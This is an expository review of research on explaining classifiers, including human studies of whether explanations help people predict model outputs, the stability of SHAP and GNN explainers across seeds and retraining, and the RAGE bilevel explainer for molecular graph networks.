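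Knowing the right answers would give a score of 50%. To reach 70%, a language model that matches every correct prediction must also match 40% of the mistakes ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$). Presumably the same texts mislead both models. Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 0.712 with either method.

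To fix this, Poché and colleagues hid the class names, so that the language model had to predict "Class_1" instead of "surgeon". They also tested a deliberately empty explanation, which gave only the real name of each hidden class. It beat every real method they compared it with, even though it did not explain why the classifier made its predictions. The test was meant to measure understanding, but it again rewarded label encoding.

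The language models in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also solve the task better without them. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors and on tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge.

### A built-in explanation against three post-hoc ones

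If people have trouble with post-hoc explanations, an ante-hoc model should do better in a direct comparison. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) reports such a comparison. Its model is a language model with an added layer of prototypes, trained for the classification task. The model measures how similar a text is to each prototype and computes its prediction from those similarities. To explain a prediction, it shows the training texts that represent the five closest prototypes.

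Three online workers judged each example. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the workers reproduced.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Question and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen prototypes | 42.3 | 48.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0 | 88.0 |
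| Integrated Gradients | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| LIME | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Five closest prototypes | 90.0 | 92.0 |

The built-in explanations scored highest on both tasks, but their lead over LIME is small. If each score is based on about 150 answers (three workers for each of 50 examples), the lead of 2.7 percentage points on the film reviews is about four answers, which could easily be due to chance.

The groups also had different tasks. Workers who saw prototypes had to say what the model had decided. Each prototype came with its label, and in their sample questionnaire all five matching reviews were labelled "positive". The model decides by similarity to labelled prototypes, so a worker could copy the label without reading the review. The sample questionnaire for LIME and the other post-hoc methods instead asked for the main sentiment of the review and did not mention a model's decision.

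Xie and colleagues also did not balance the examples by whether the model was right. Their best model classified 97% of the film reviews correctly, so a worker who understood the review and ignored the explanation would nearly always match it. The workers' score of 42% with random prototypes is a further sign that they followed the labels, because most people can judge the sentiment of a film review correctly more often than that.

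Hase and Bansal's prototype model had a fairer test, with mixed results. People's accuracy rose by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation and fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points in forward simulation. Even in this test, the prototype method explained its own network while LIME and anchors explained a different one, so differences between the networks may have affected the scores.

### When people can see the weights

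Luong and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations for depending on weights that the user doesn't have. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in which people could see the relevant weights. The 173 participants tried to predict whether two models would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a widely used neural network for text.

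Participants first guessed the model's prediction for a review. In the training rounds, they then saw an explanation and could edit the review and watch the prediction change as they typed. For the linear model, the explanation highlighted each word according to its weight, which describes exactly how the model works. After every two training reviews, participants took a test on a new review without an explanation.

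People who had seen the linear model's weights correctly guessed 54.5% of its predictions, compared with 53.1% for people who had seen no explanation. For BERT, the figures were 56.4% with LIME, 56.6% with Integrated Gradients and 57.1% with no explanation. None of these differences is significant. The linear model, though transparent, was as hard to predict as BERT. A hotel review contains many words, each with a small effect, and a person who knows some of the weights still has to add them up.

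Arora and colleagues also asked people to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its prediction, without altering the guest's experience. They trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group that model's weights and the 20 words most typical of each class. In later tests without explanations, this group's edits changed BERT's prediction for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group that had no explanations. The post-hoc explanation therefore taught people something they could apply to new reviews, although it did not make them better at predicting BERT's output.

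Seeing a model's weights helps people predict its output more when the model has fewer features. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. The two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same rounded predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so only the presentation differed.

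People predicted the model's prices best when they saw the weights of the two-feature version. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Seeing the weights could also make people less likely to notice serious mistakes. The model's prices were far too high for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and in the first experiment participants who saw the weights corrected these prices less. The difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted participants.

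*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) also tested the effect of complexity, by having 1,000 people work through a model's calculations for a given input and for a slightly changed one. They did better with decision trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. These results support building simple models, but a GNN with a trained explainer in front of it still performs many operations.

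People also draw conclusions about transparent models that the explanations don't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people exact explanations of a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of disease. The participants then judged whether statements were true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. For example, a chart of feature importance shows how much a model relies on insulin levels, but people can't infer from it whether higher insulin raises the predicted risk.

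For statements that the explanation could settle, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with a plot of how two features change the prediction, 68% with a chart of feature importance, and only 50% with the full model. They did worse on statements that went beyond the explanation. Counterfactuals led to the fewest errors on these, but only 39% of answers correctly said that the statement was impossible to infer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. With feature importance and with the full model, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't.

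Xuan and colleagues chose transparent models so that unfaithful explanations could not cause participants' errors. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, and experts might be more careful. But someone who concludes from an importance chart that more insulin means more risk will mispredict the model's output for a patient with higher insulin, even if the chart is faithful.

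People also fail with exact explanations of transparent models, and they sometimes succeed with post-hoc explanations of neural networks, so their failures are not specific to post-hoc explanations. Their success depends more on how many facts they have to combine and whether what they learn from one input applies to the next. Training an explainer together with its classifier could help with both, for example by making explanations shorter and more consistent across molecules, but none of these studies tested that with people.

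A fair test on molecules would have to avoid the problems in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. It could use molecules on which an ante-hoc model and an ordinary GNN make the same predictions, with as many wrong predictions as right ones. Chemists would study explanations from one of the two models and then predict its output for new molecules. They would not see the bond scores for the new molecules, because those scores might reveal the model's output.

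## How post-hoc explanations change with retraining, seeds and noise

Most of these studies showed people a single explanation for each prediction. A second run of the same explainer might have given them a different one, and they might have drawn a different conclusion about the model. Kosan and colleagues treat such instability as another reason to train the explainer together with the GNN. Whether it counts against the explainer depends on what changed between the two explanations. There are four main possibilities:

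- With a new explainer seed, the model, the input and the prediction stay the same. Only the random numbers inside the explainer change.
- Retraining keeps the data and the type of model, but new random starting weights or a new order of examples lead to different final weights.
- A new architecture replaces one type of model with another, such as a linear model with a tree-based one.
- A perturbed input is a slightly altered version of the original, such as a molecule with an extra bond. The model stays the same.

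### Measuring overlap

The usual measure for subgraph explanations is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E, E') = \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

If one run picks bonds 1, 2 and 3 of a molecule and the next picks bonds 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four bonds picked in total, so $J$ = 2/4 = 0.5. Two ten-bond explanations that share eight bonds have $J$ = 8/12 = 0.67.

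Some overlap happens by chance, especially in small graphs. Two random choices of ten bonds from a molecule with 31 bonds share about three, which gives a score of about 0.19. In a molecule with 16 bonds, they share about six, which gives a score of about 0.45.

### New seeds and new architectures on graphs

Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer on one fixed GNN with three different seeds and compared the ten highest-scoring edges from each run. They also trained GNNs of three other designs, which differ mainly in how they combine information from neighbouring nodes, and compared the explanations with those for the original design. The table averages their results for two explainers. The chance column gives the approximate score for two random sets of ten edges from a graph of average size.

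| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new design | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
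| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

On Mutagenicity, GNNExplainer's score of 0.47 means two runs on the same molecule and GNN share about six of their ten edges. On IMDB-B, two runs on the same graph share about three. GNNExplainer's scores fall steadily as the graphs get larger, so much of the difference between datasets probably comes from the fixed limit of ten edges.

GNNExplainer also scores about the same whether the seed or the GNN's design changes. Its low scores across designs are therefore weak evidence of whether the GNNs reason differently, because its explanations of a single GNN vary almost as much. RCExplainer is more informative. It looks for a set of edges that matters to the prediction and that small changes to the graph do not affect. On Proteins, it scores 0.88 across seeds but only 0.40 across designs, so most of the disagreement across designs comes from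 the change of GNN.

RCExplainer is also a post-hoc method, and its scores across seeds reach 0.95 to 0.97 on AIDS. A post-hoc explainer can therefore be fairly repeatable, which makes it hard to attribute GNNExplainer's instability on a fixed GNN to post-hoc explanation in general.

GNNExplainer chose different edges from run to run, but the sufficiency of its explanations hardly varied. Kosan and colleagues conclude that a graph can have several explanations of similar quality. If either of a molecule's two nitro groups is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic", one run may return the first group and another the second, and both answers are correct.

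The benchmark's stability scores for counterfactuals are less useful because they can be near 1 even when the counterfactuals disagree completely about which bond matters. RCExplainer scores between 0.96 and 0.98 across seeds on Mutagenicity, but these scores compare the whole altered molecules, which usually differ from the original by a single bond. Two counterfactuals that each delete a different bond from a 31-bond molecule still share 29 bonds and score 29/31 ≈ 0.94.

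### Sampling noise in SHAP

SHAP can also produce different explanations for the same model and input. To treat a feature as unknown, it fills in values from a sample of other cases, called the background, so a different sample can change the ranking of features.

Changing the background data can change how SHAP ranks features, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. For model A, $2a + b - 3c$, and the input (1,1,0), SHAP ranks $c$ first if every feature is present in half of the background cases. If the background instead has four cases, of which one contains $a$, two contain $b$ and one contains $c$, the scores are 1½ for $a$, ½ for $b$ and ¾ for $c$, so $a$ ranks first.

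In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network for tabular data, with a background of 100 cases, the number that SHAP's tutorials commonly use. On a credit dataset with 45,000 people, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people each, the feature that ranked first on average kept first place in about 96% of runs.

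The scores themselves moved very little. Hwang and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between sets of scores, and almost none of the comparisons exceeded the level they took as a sign of real disagreement. But a small change can reorder features with similar scores, and people usually read these explanations as ranked lists.

A common alternative to a random background sample is a few typical cases found by K-Means clustering. This made SHAP much more repeatable, but the results often differed from those computed with all the training data as background. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from that reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random samples.

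Explanations also vary with the choice of explainer. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, found that five explainers disagreed systematically about the same students and models, and that expert educators disagreed about which explanations to trust.

### Retraining and correlated features

Even an exact explainer can give a different answer after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if retrained models can rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can meet all of these requirements:

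- It is faithful, so it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- It is stable, so it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete, so it never leaves two features tied.

To prove this, suppose retraining can produce either model A or model B, and model B computes $a + 2b - 3c$. A faithful ranking puts $a$ above $b$ for model A and $b$ above $a$ for model B. A stable and complete ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

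The theorem's practical importance depends on how often feature rankings reverse between models, and correlated features make reversals likely. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, most of the importance is attributed to the one that the first tree happens to use, because only a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the other feature's variance remains for later trees, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. With another seed, the first tree may use the other feature, and the ranking may reverse.

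Caraker and colleagues derive that the trees should use the favoured feature $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often, or 5.3 times as often when $\rho$ is 0.9. In their experiment, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlations, but the theorem does not depend on the formula.

They then trained 50 such models on the same breast cancer data with different seeds and computed SHAP scores on a fixed test set. They called a pair of features unstable if the order of the two features reversed in more than 10% of the comparisons between models. Of 435 pairs, 102 (23%) were unstable. When the split between training and test data also varied, 37% were unstable.

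Correlation alone did not make a pair unstable. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order of importance in 48% of comparisons, about as often as chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of real loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

Such reversals could matter to people affected by a decision. Caraker and colleagues compared 25 models in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason for their rejection depending on which model the lender used.

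The rankings varied even more with neural networks. Across 20 networks, 87% of the feature pairs were unstable, although differences in the test data may account for some of this. When the researchers kept one network and changed only SHAP's background cases, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 cases and 4% with 200, so sampling noise had a much smaller effect here than retraining.

Hwang and colleagues found the same for most models on small datasets, but sampling noise mattered more on large ones. The two studies are compatible because the breast cancer dataset has only 569 cases. Caraker and colleagues also averaged SHAP scores over many test cases, which cancels much of the sampling noise, while Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions.

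### Which part of training matters

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied the sources of randomness in training separately in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 neural networks on five datasets and varied the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.9% whichever source they varied.

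Feature attributions were compared only where two networks predicted the same class. Of the sources of variation between networks, new starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the most important features on tabular data. The sources differed less on images. A larger Rashomon set (the set of near-optimal networks) did not always mean less agreement between explanations. The set's size matters to the case for searching it for an explainable model, but it is a poor guide to how much explanations will vary within it.

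Changing the type of model usually has a larger effect than changing the seed. In Thackshanaramana's comparison of models that made the same prediction, feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. For 200 people in an income dataset, the top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. The tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the linear model on education, sex and age.

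Neural networks were a partial exception. Two networks of the same type had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based or linear model.

Thackshanaramana also compared tree-based XGBoost models that differed only in their seeds. The models' rankings matched perfectly, which Thackshanaramana took as evidence that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost ignores the seed unless the user tells it to sample rows or features at random. Thackshanaramana used the default settings, so the rankings probably matched because the models were identical.

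### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models, which they call DASH. The resulting ranking is not complete, because features that are equally important on average end up tied. The ranking of the two measures of tumour size reversed in 45% of comparisons between single models and in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. There were no reversals between averages of 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so this may be because they compared the same average with itself.

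The average also does not describe any particular model. Someone using the averaged weights of models A and B would predict a score of 1.5 for (1,0,0), where A gives 2 and B gives 1. DASH can show which features tend to matter across models, but it leaves out the information a person needs to predict the scores of the model in use.

### Altered inputs and deceptive models

Kosan and colleagues added random edges to graphs to test how much the explanations changed. Explanations from PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which learn from many graphs, changed less than those from GNNExplainer, which starts from scratch on each graph. GNNExplainer also did worst when they altered the features of some nodes. Some of this gap may come from random seeds, since GNNExplainer's explanations vary even when the graph stays the same.

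Adding an edge can also change a graph significantly. A new bond between two distant atoms can create a ring, and if the GNN responds to rings, the explanation should change. It is reasonable to require stable explanations under noise only if the noise doesn't change how the GNN reaches its prediction.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made barely visible changes to photographs that greatly altered the explanation but left the prediction unchanged. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues traced this weakness to the curvature of the network's output.

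The earlier example of a line with a tiny ripple, $1 - x + \tfrac{1}{1000}\sin(3000x)$, shows the effect. Its slope is 2 at $x = 0$ and about −4 at $x = 0.001$, although the output changes by less than 0.001. A gradient explanation is correct at both points, but it is unstable because the model's slope changes sharply. Smoothing the model or averaging its slope over nearby points would make the explanation steadier.

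Slack and colleagues (2020) manipulated the model instead of the input. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs that often look unlike real data. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these queries and gives unbiased answers to them, while still discriminating against real people. Hsia and colleagues used a similar trick to inflate sufficiency scores.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the attack on criminal-justice data and obtained almost the same results. The attack's success depended on how well the model recognized artificial inputs, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition. LIME became much easier to fool above a score of about 0.75, while SHAP's explanations deteriorated gradually from about 0.5.

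As a defence, Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination stayed effective up to an F1 score of about 0.75 and then gradually became less so. They tested it only against models built to deceive LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need an attack designed for the combination.

These deceptive models can produce perfectly repeatable explanations that would still mislead anyone trying to predict how the models treat real people. Stability measurements can therefore miss the failures that matter most to users.

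### Explanations that barely depend on the model

An explanation can also be too stable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, working backwards from the last layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its predictions should change considerably.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the later layers were randomized, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same. Guided backpropagation tends to trace the outlines of objects, so its maps look convincing even when the network can't recognize anything. It also did no better than a random ranking in the ROAR experiment.

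The test can show that an explanation doesn't depend on the weights, but passing it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a method could respond strongly to new weights and still describe them wrongly. High stability scores don't show faithfulness either. A program that always returned a molecule's carbon ring would score 1.00 across seeds, retrained models and architectures without using any of them.

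### When a changed explanation is a correct one

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that different models should get different explanations. This is a good answer for retraining and new architectures, but only after allowing for the explainer's own noise. RCExplainer's drop from 0.88 to 0.40 on Proteins could reflect real differences between GNNs, whereas GNNExplainer's score of 0.28 in both cases gives no evidence of such differences. The reply does not apply when the model and input are fixed. In that case, either the explainer is unreliable, or several explanations are correct and it shows only one. Larger samples can make the explainer more reliable, but they take more computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once with a background of 100 cases. If several explanations are correct, showing more than one would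 help.

How much retraining matters also depends on what the person wants to know. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining what one model learned from explaining what models of its kind tend to learn. A chemist who wants to predict the outputs of the GNN on their own computer needs the first kind of explanation, and it doesn't matter to them that another training run would have produced a different one. But if they want to know which structures cause mutations, they should worry if the answer changes with the seed, because the data then don't determine the answer.

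Joint training would not remove this second difficulty. The theorem covers any faithful ranking of features, whether the explainer came before or after the model was trained. If two features carry nearly the same information, a jointly trained explainer may also favour one in one run and the other in the next.

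## RAGE, an explainer trained together with its classifier

Kosan, Silva and Singh proposed RAGE in 2023 as an alternative to post-hoc explanation. Its explainer gives every bond in a molecule a weight, and its classifier learns to predict from the weighted molecule.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give a reason for training the explainer and classifier together that doesn't depend on human readers. A finished GNN has learned only from whole graphs, so its predictions may be wrong when a post-hoc explainer feeds it part of a molecule, and the explainer then learns from those errors. A classifier trained on the explainer's output from the start doesn't have this problem.

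To support this, Miao and colleagues ran PGExplainer on ten GNNs they had trained with different random seeds. They measured explanation AUC, the chance that a bond from the correct explanation scores higher than a bond outside it (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). On mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer averaged 60.9, with a standard deviation of 17.1. GSAT, their own ante-hoc model, averaged 99.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The comparison slightly understates how well PGExplainer can do, because they scored it after its last pass through the data. Its explanations were good in the first five to ten passes and then got worse. Luo and colleagues had reported 87.3 for PGExplainer on a GNN they had selected.

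### From a molecule to weighted bonds

RAGE's explainer starts with a GNN that computes a vector for every atom. For a bond between atoms $i$ and $j$, it combines the two vectors as follows:

$$h_{ij} = [\max(h_i, h_j);\ \min(h_i, h_j)]$$

The maximum and minimum apply to each position of the vectors separately, and the semicolon joins the two results end to end. If $h_i$ = (0.2, 0.9) and $h_j$ = (0.7, 0.1), then $h_{ij}$ = (0.7, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). Swapping the atoms gives the same result. PGExplainer instead joins the atoms' vectors in the order of their numbering in the data file, so renumbering the atoms can change a bond's score.

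The max-and-min rule has a small drawback, because it does not preserve which number came from which atom. Two atoms with the vectors (0.7, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.1) would produce the same $h_{ij}$ as the pair above, and therefore the same weight.

A small neural network then turns $h_{ij}$ into a weight $z_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. With $Z$ as the table of these weights and $A$ as the table of bonds, the classifier receives

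$$A_Z = Z \odot A$$

in place of $A$, along with the atoms' features, which stay as they were. The classifier is itself a GNN.

### Training in two loops

The simplest way to train both parts would be to update them together on the same molecules. RAGE uses bilevel optimization instead. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The algorithm splits the training molecules into two groups, called training and support. In 2023 each group had half the molecules.
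2. The explainer weights the bonds of the training group. These weights stay fixed while the classifier takes $T$ steps to learn the labels.
3. The explainer weights the bonds of the support group, and the classifier predicts their labels.
4. The algorithm updates the explainer to reduce the errors on the support group.

Written as equations, the outer problem chooses the bond weights and the inner problem chooses the classifier's weights $\theta$:

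$$Z^* = \arg\min_Z \; \ell^{sup}\big(C(\theta^*, Z, D^{sup}),\, y^{sup}\big)$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \ell^{tr}\big(C(\theta, Z^*, D^{tr}),\, y^{tr}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $D$ and $y$ are the molecules and labels of each group, and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice, the outer step changes the explainer's weights instead of $Z$ directly, because the explainer must later handle new molecules.

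Changing the bond weights would also change the trained classifier, and the outer step has to account for this. The algorithm therefore stores all $T$ inner steps and backpropagates through them.

Suppose, for example, that two molecules share a bond, but one is mutagenic (label 1) and the other is harmless (label 0), so the bond doesn't help tell them apart. The classifier predicts $\theta z$, where $z$ is the bond's weight, and the loss is half the squared error. $\theta$ starts at 0 and $z$ at 0.8, and both have a step size of 0.5.

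If the mutagenic molecule is in the training group, one inner step raises $\theta$ to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The classifier then predicts 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the harmless molecule, which should get 0. Since $\theta$ is 0.5$z$ after the inner step, the support loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5z \cdot z)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}z^4.$$

Its slope at $z$ = 0.8 is 0.256, so the outer step lowers $z$ to 0.672. If we swap the molecules, the classifier's initial prediction of 0 is already correct for the harmless one, so neither $\theta$ nor $z$ changes.

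Ordinary joint training on both molecules makes the useless bond more prominent, the opposite of bilevel training's effect. The first step again raises $\theta$ to 0.4, and the second raises $z$ to 0.872, because a larger $z$ moves the prediction towards 0.5, the best compromise between the two labels.

This is the reason to expect better generalization. The explainer gains nothing from a pattern that helps with one group but fails on the other, and the groups change every round. This doesn't guard against patterns that hold throughout the dataset, because they appear in both groups.

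The 2023 version also restarted the classifier from new random weights in every round, for up to 100 rounds of 20 inner steps each, so the explanations had to be useful to many classifiers in turn. This should make it harder for the explainer to encode the label in its explanations, although a new classifier may need only a few steps to relearn a simple code.

Neither equation pushes the bond weights towards zero. The 2023 version added a small penalty to do this. Luong and colleagues write in the revision that the outer loss favours compact explanations, but their equation for that loss has no term that does this.

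### How GSAT differs

GSAT also trains its explainer and classifier together, but in a single loop. Its explainer gives each bond a probability $p$, and during training GSAT keeps or drops the bond at random with that probability. The classifier has to predict the label from what remains. A penalty, added up over all bonds, discourages the explainer from making the selection predictable:

$$p \ln(p/r) + (1 - p) \ln\big((1 - p)/(1 - r)\big)$$

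The constant $r$ is usually 0.7. The penalty is zero when $p$ is 0.7, 0.36 when it is 1, and 0.79 when it is 0.1. A bond that doesn't help with the prediction therefore drifts towards 0.7, while an important bond rises towards 1, because losing it at random would reduce accuracy. To explain a prediction, GSAT ranks the bonds by $p$. Unimportant bonds keep a substantial probability, whereas RAGE tends to give them lower weights.

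Miao and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this objective selects exactly the subgraph that determines the label, even if other parts of the graph correlate with the label in the training data. The proof requires a one-to-one match between these subgraphs and the labels, apart from random noise. Mutagenicity breaks this condition if a nitro group and an amino group can each make a molecule mutagenic. However, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that GSAT can reach the lowest possible error while encoding the label in irrelevant nodes. RAGE has no theorem like Miao and colleagues', and relies on the split between training and support molecules to discourage accidental patterns.

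### The 2023 results

Kosan, Silva and Singh tested RAGE on a wide range of graphs, including molecules, proteins and networks of film actors. One dataset, Sunglasses, turns photographs of faces into graphs in which each pixel is a node and edges join nearby pixels. The task is to tell whether the person is wearing sunglasses. RAGE's AUC, the percentage chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 99.4 ± 0.4 (± gives the standard deviation across runs). The best of the other methods scored 93.7 ± 1.2, and the gap is far too large to be noise.

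They also retrained GNNs on the explanations alone for four datasets, and RAGE did best overall. In a third experiment, they added between 1 and 32 random edges to each molecule in Mutagenicity and tested how robust the explanations were. The average molecule has fewer than 32 bonds.

RAGE performed well, but among the other methods, the ante-hoc ones were not consistently better than the post-hoc ones. TAGE, which is post-hoc, was among the strongest competitors, along with the ante-hoc method GIB. The explanations from ProtGNN, an ante-hoc method that explains its predictions by comparing graphs with learned prototypes, were unstable under noise. If post-hoc training were the main cause of fragile explanations, TAGE should have done worse than ProtGNN.

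In a case study, the task was to detect a clique, a set of nodes all joined to one another, hidden in a random graph. RAGE highlighted the clique's five nodes, but the post-hoc explainers did not, although the GNN they were explaining classified such graphs well. GIB and ProtGNN came closest to RAGE. The 2023 argument predicts this kind of result, though the case study shows it for only one graph.

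### What the revision kept and changed

The revision covers only molecules and replaces most of the datasets and competing explainers. It drops the Sunglasses dataset and no longer compares RAGE with TAGE, GIB or ProtGNN. Luong and colleagues still say they show that RAGE's explanations are more robust to noise than the alternatives, but the revision has no experiment with noisy graphs. The claim depends on the 2023 experiment, in which TAGE was one of the closest competitors.

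In the revision, RAGE's classifier is built on GIN, a standard GNN design, so GIN alone is the natural comparison. The BBBP dataset covers whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain, and the other datasets concern toxicity. The figures are AUCs over ten runs.

| Dataset | GIN alone | RAGE |
|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 65.9 ± 1.9 | 67.1 ± 2.1 |
| ClinTox | 83.5 ± 5.0 | 85.8 ± 4.2 |
| Tox21 | 74.3 ± 1.0 | 74.6 ± 0.7 |
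| ToxCast | 61.7 ± 0.7 | 62.1 ± 0.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 87.4 ± 1.2 | 87.7 ± 1.6 |

Every gain is smaller than the spread between runs. All five gains favour RAGE, which would happen about once in 32 times if the two models were equally good. But the gains also depend on the number of inner steps, which is five in these results. With one inner step, RAGE scores 72.8 on Tox21 and 61.0 on ToxCast, below GIN on both. The safest reading is that RAGE predicts about as well as GIN. That still counts in its favour, because people often assume that a model must be less accurate to be explainable.

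To score the explanations, Luong and colleagues used simple rules to label real molecules from a chemical database. In Lactam, a molecule is positive if it contains a lactam, a ring that includes an amide group. In BenLac, it is positive if it contains a lactam but no benzoyl group (a benzene ring attached to a carbon–oxygen double bond). In BenLacM, every molecule has one group or the other, and the task is to say which. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they know the correct explanation. Precision is the percentage of the ten highest-scoring edges that belong to that explanation.

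| Dataset and measure | RAGE | GSAT | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactam, AUC | 98.2 ± 1.6 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 96.9 ± 0.8 | 80.1 ± 1.7 |
| Lactam, precision | 85.9 ± 6.8 | 80.1 ± 6.7 | 87.4 ± 4.1 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |
| BenLac, AUC | 81.7 ± 7.9 | 84.5 ± 8.3 | 73.3 ± 1.9 | 51.7 ± 1.1 |
| BenLac, precision | 87.0 ± 8.4 | 73.5 ± 10.6 | 71.6 ± 2.6 | 65.2 ± 6.8 |
| BenLacM, AUC | 92.9 ± 2.8 | 74.1 ± 7.5 | 86.5 ± 1.8 | 57.6 ± 0.8 |
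| BenLacM, precision | 83.6 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 11.5 | 81.0 ± 0.1 | 36.4 ± 1.5 |

RAGE has the best overall record, with clear leads over PGExplainer in precision on BenLac and in AUC on BenLacM. But the table doesn't quite support Luong and colleagues' conclusion that ante-hoc methods generally do better than post-hoc ones. PGExplainer beats GSAT in three of the six rows, including both for BenLacM, and has the best precision on Lactam. The gap between the two post-hoc methods is often larger than the gap between RAGE and PGExplainer.

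The experiment that retrains a model on explanations alone now covers one dataset, Mutagenicity, instead of four. RAGE ranked first and GSAT second. TAGE would have been a stronger baseline than the two post-hoc methods included, PGExplainer and GNNExplainer.

### Is it joint training or bilevel training that helps?

Luong and colleagues also trained a version of RAGE in a single loop, with one loss for both the explainer and the classifier. On Tox21, its AUC was 65.3 ± 2.4, compared with 74.6 ± 0.7 for the full method. The single-loop version is also ante-hoc, since the two parts learn together, but it scored nine points below a plain GIN. So on this dataset, joint training by itself lowered the AUC, and the bilevel scheme made up for the drop.

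A single loop does not always have this effect. GSAT uses one and scored 72.9 on Tox21. GSAT's random selection may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues removed it, so that the classifier received fixed weights between 0 and 1, much as in single-loop RAGE. On artificial graphs whose background is a misleading clue to the label during training, explanation AUC fell from 79.8 to 59.6, and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 40.3%, about the same as a plain GIN.

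In the 2023 version, Kosan, Silva and Singh had rated the single loop more highly, describing it as more accurate than the other methods on most of their datasets. The difference in datasets may explain the change, but the change leaves some doubt about how much of RAGE's performance comes from the bilevel scheme in general.

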